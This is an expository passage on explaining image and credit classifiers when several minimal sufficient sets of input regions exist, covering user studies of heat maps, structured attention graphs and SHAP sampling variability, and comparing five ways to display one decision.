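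Leaving out redundant regions can mislead people who act on the explanation. For example, a lender's model might refuse anyone with a low income or a short credit history. For an applicant who has both, each fact is a minimal sufficient set for the refusal. If the applicant is told only about the income, they may find a better-paid job, apply again and be refused again. The minimal removal set, which contains both facts, shows what has to change.

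Whoever supplies the explanation can also choose the most flattering set of inputs. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) studies this problem for explanations that describe a minimal change to the input. Methods define "minimal" differently, and one method can return several valid answers for the same decision. If income and postcode were each enough for a model to refuse a loan, the lender could truthfully mention only income.

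Showing only one sufficient set can mislead, as in the tennis photograph that MultEx analyzed. Two of the photograph's three sufficient sets for "racket" contain part of the racket, while the third, which has the highest confidence, contains part of the player's shorts. A tool that picked one set at random would miss the shorts two times out of three, and in those cases the network would appear to have recognized the racket. If the tool picked the most confident set instead, users would see only the shorts, and the network would appear not to need the racket. Chockler and colleagues call the shorts a concerning finding for anyone who uses the model. It is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the shorts affected the label of the full photograph.

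Showing every set is impractical when there are thousands. But when Chockler and colleagues required each set only to produce the original label and allowed no overlap between sets, about 1% of images had more than six. Most lists of separate sets would therefore be short, although they would leave out overlapping alternatives such as the cat's second eye.

### What readers take a highlight to mean

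No study here directly tests whether people assume a model needed everything its heat map highlights. The closest evidence comes from *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022), in which participants tried to work out which features of artificial animals a network used. Thirty-eight of them expected the system to highlight a relevant feature completely and consistently. One participant, who read the highlight as marking exactly what the network needed, argued that if the position of the legs mattered, the system would have highlighted only the legs and spine instead of the whole animal.

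People may also conclude that whatever an explanation leaves out is irrelevant. In the same study, 29 participants saw no change in the background of images altered to shift the network's prediction and inferred that the background didn't matter. A reader who makes the same inference from {A, C} would conclude that the network ignores eye B.

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) studied such inferences in *Explanation Navigator*, using explanations of credit decisions. They interviewed nine people without machine-learning training and showed them explanations that included the smallest set of changes that would alter a decision. Seven thought the features in that set were the most important for the original decision. In the cat photograph, the smallest such change is to cover the outline, so this reasoning would overlook both eyes.

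The researchers then tested 316 people online, some of whom saw importance scores for each feature. Without further help, these participants correctly answered 67.6% of the questions that could be answered from the scores. On questions that could not, they correctly chose "cannot tell from this explanation" only 28.7% of the time. A chatbot that explained the limits of the scores raised this to 49.7%, and one that also supplied a suitable second explanation raised it to 65.7%. Participants could not use the chatbots during the test, so the improvement came from what they had learned earlier.

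Simply adding explanations was less effective. When the interviewees saw three kinds side by side, they tended to rely on a favorite, and some thought a mistaken reading was confirmed when two explanations seemed to agree. A second sufficient set may therefore need a caption such as "either of these is enough". This suggestion is an extrapolation, because Xuan and colleagues used tables of financial data and never asked whether the model needed every feature with a high score. An earlier study, *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), also found that people understood what explanations stated but struggled to recognize what the explanations left unspecified.

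Importance scores can also mislead people who add them up. In interviews with 20 undergraduates, *CoAX* (2026) found that some concentrated on the features with the highest scores, and one added up the rest to see whether they outweighed the highest. In the cat example, the sum doesn't track the model's output. When one eye disappears, the total of the visible regions' Shapley values falls from 1 to 5/6, but the output stays at 1. When both eyes disappear, the total falls to 2/3, while the output falls to 0.

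### Testing a graph against heat maps

*Structured Attention Graphs for Understanding Deep Image Classifications* (Shitole, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduces the *structured attention graph*, a display that shows several sufficient sets and how the network's confidence changes when each loses a patch. The top row contains up to three sets, chosen to overlap as little as possible. Lines lead down from each set to versions with one patch removed, each labeled with the network's confidence. The graph stops branching once the confidence drops below 40%.

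Sixty engineering students in three groups took part in a test of the graph. Each student answered ten questions about photographs that a VGG network had labeled. Each question showed two copies of a photograph with different parts blurred, and the student predicted which copy the network would give the original label with more confidence. Students answered first without an explanation and then with either a graph or a heat map from one of two methods.

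| Explanation | Average correct answers out of 10 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Structured attention graph | 8.6 | 1.7 |
| I-GOS heat map | 5.4 | 1.2 |
| Grad-CAM heat map | 5.3 | 1.0 |

Guessing would produce five correct answers. The same team reports in *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) that students averaged 57% without an explanation, so the heat maps gave no benefit. The team suspects that the maps led students to focus on a single explanation. Students with the graph took about 70% longer than those with heat maps.

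The graph also helped students recognize their mistakes. Students with the graph were less confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones, while students with heat maps were about equally confident in both. Chockler and colleagues cite this study as evidence that people value several explanations because having them increases confidence in the classification. But the students rated their confidence in their own answers, not in the network. Higher trust would also be a poor goal, since the Oregon team found in many of its studies that simple heat maps raised trust without improving people's predictions of the network's output.

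Another 40 students, bringing the total to 100, tested two reduced versions. One showed only the top row of sufficient sets, and the other kept the whole graph but removed a feature that highlighted the relevant parts when a student clicked on an answer. Both groups scored significantly lower than students with the full version. The top row alone took less time to read than the full version, and the graph without highlighting took more.

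Presentation made a large difference. Students took 140% longer with an earlier graph that lacked this guidance than with no explanation, and their performance didn't improve. They spent much of that time matching patches between images. Adding the highlighting cut response times by 30% and raised accuracy from 66% to 86%. However, *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, found mixed results for interactive displays.

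The experiment does not settle the dispute over trimming, because no group saw a single minimal set. The graph also had an advantage over the heat maps that was unrelated to redundancy, since it listed the network's confidence for partly hidden photographs and the questions were about such photographs. Scores were lower for the top row alone, which fits this explanation because that version left out the confidence figures for smaller sets. The photographs came from only ten classes, and the later paper describes them as images with multiple explanations, so the results may not apply to images with only one. The students also did not have to find shortcuts or judge whether a decision was justified.

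### Different explanations that are both correct

Because of redundancy, two methods, or two runs of one method, can return different sets of regions and both be correct. For the same classifier and cat photograph, one search may return {A, C} and another {B, C}. Results can also differ because the searches answer different questions. A search for regions that are enough to produce the label may return {A, C}, while a search for the smallest removal that changes the label returns {C}.

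To tell this from error, one can run the model on each reported set, then drop its regions one at a time.

| Reported set | Label when only the set remains | After dropping one more region | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A, C} | cat | not cat in both cases | minimal and sufficient |
| {B, C} | cat | not cat in both cases | minimal and sufficient |
| {A, B, C} | cat | still cat without either eye | sufficient but over-complete |
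| {A, D} | not cat | not applicable | not sufficient |

A further test shows whether the regions that differ between two valid sets are interchangeable. In the full photograph, covering only A or only B leaves the label at "cat", but covering both changes it. If the label had stayed the same with both covered, the model would have had a third way to reach it, and the search would have to continue.

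These checks require the same model, output, confidence threshold and filler for both sets. Two tools that use different fillers may disagree even if both calculate correctly. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) acknowledges that no single way of treating missing features fully describes a model. Explanations can also disagree because the models differ. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) examines models that give the same predictions but different attributions, such as a decision tree and a linear model. Both explanations may be correct, and their disagreement doesn't show that either model is redundant.

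Shapley values need a different test because a fixed model, input and filler distribution have only one exact set of scores, which software usually estimates by sampling. On the cat photograph, a run that sampled only one order of adding regions would give all the credit to one region. The first run might credit eye A and the second eye B. These would look like two alternative explanations, but both would be poor estimates of the exact scores of 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3.

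Sampling more orders reduces the error but doesn't settle which eye ranks higher. With 100 random orders, the outline gets the credit in about 67 and each eye in about 17. One eye usually comes out slightly ahead by chance, and a second run reverses their order about half the time. When that happens, the top two regions are {A, C} in one run and {B, C} in the other, and both sets are sufficient.

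Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how often this kind of variation changes an explanation. In one example, a model refuses a loan with high confidence, and the top three features from two runs of SHAP are completely different. They are credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in the first run, and savings, checking account status and credit history in the second. On a larger credit dataset, again with one fixed neural network, the top feature differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs. An improved sampling method lowered this to 32.0%.

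They describe such explanations as internally valid, but also state that the exact scores are unique once the filler distribution is fixed. The differences therefore don't show that the model has several sufficient sets. To show that, each group of three features would have to pass a preservation test. Close scores make reordering more likely, whether the features are interchangeable or merely have similar effects.

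Agreement between runs doesn't prove an explanation correct either. A version of SHAP that replaces the comparison data with a few cluster averages was much more consistent from run to run. Yet for a decision tree on the same credit data, 89% of its top-three lists differed substantially from those based on the full training data, compared with 6% for ordinary random sampling. Hwang and colleagues point out that using cluster averages slightly changes the quantity SHAP estimates.

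Two sufficient sets are compatible with each other. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes a harder problem with explanations of a network's internal workings, where incompatible accounts of the algorithm can pass the same tests. It argues that whether having several valid explanations is a problem depends on what people need the explanation for. The choice between displays also depends on what people need the explanation for.

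### Five displays of the same decision

The cat photograph has two minimal sufficient sets, so each display is easy to write out. D is the wallpaper, which the classifier ignores.

| Display | What it shows | Does it show that the label survives the loss of eye A? |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map of Shapley values | A 1/6, B 1/6, C 2/3, D 0 | No |
| One minimal set | {A, C} | No |
| List of sets | {A, C}, {B, C} | Yes |
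| Graph | {A, C} and {B, C} marked "cat", with {A}, {B} and {C} below them marked "not cat" | Yes |
| Three-way label | C in every set, A and B in some, D in none | Yes |

The three-way label fits on a single picture with three colors, however many sets there are. Like responsibility scores, it doesn't show which regions can replace each other. A list of sets does, but it can become far too long. For the all-green image, where any half of the pixels is enough, a sentence stating the rule is better than any of the five displays.

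An incomplete search can also make the three-way label wrong. In the cat photograph, a search that allows no overlap may find only {B, C}. The labels would then put eye B in every set and eye A in none, although the two eyes have the same role. Covering B alone would expose the mistake about B. The mistake about A is harder to detect, so "in none of the sets found" is a safer label than "in none".

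Merging interchangeable regions would shorten the display further, for example to "the outline and an eye". The Oregon team had trouble with this when it tried to summarize a bird classifier in a few visual concepts. One concept marked the red patch on the heads of male downy woodpeckers but a different area on females, which lack the patch. The summary had merged two kinds of evidence into one concept that reproduced the network's output accurately but had no single meaning for a person.

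A list of clearly different sets is the best starting point for finding shortcuts because an unwanted cue can be in any of them. In the tennis photograph, for example, the shorts appear only in the third set. Heat maps can also reveal shortcuts if they are detailed enough. The Oregon team's high-resolution maps of a COVID-19 classifier sometimes highlighted printed characters on the X-rays, while Grad-CAM's coarser map had highlighted only the chest. Further tests confirmed that the characters alone could produce a positive result for some patients.

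A graph can reveal a cue that no single sufficient set would show. A VGG network mistook a seashore for a shopping cart because of a fence along the coast. Its confidence was 52% with the fence alone and more than 83% with the fence and its reflection. The reflection alone was not enough, but the graph showed how much it added to the confidence.

One minimal sufficient set may be enough to justify a single decision, as long as the explanation states that other sets exist and how the tool chose this one. For example, a radiologist checking a positive scan can begin with one area of bleeding that is sufficient for the result. Someone who wants to overturn a decision needs a minimal removal set instead, because correcting only one of two sufficient reasons leaves the decision unchanged.

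Predicting what happens when part of the input disappears requires information about combinations of regions. The graph has the best experimental support for this task, and its confidence figures help when the output declines gradually. For a yes-or-no decision, a list of minimal removal sets is more direct. The cat's list is {C} and {A, B}, so the label changes exactly when C is lost or both A and B are lost, provided that restoring a region never takes the label away. This list can also be much shorter than the list of sufficient sets. If a model needs one sensor from each of 20 interchangeable pairs, an engineer only has to watch for the failure of both sensors in any pair.
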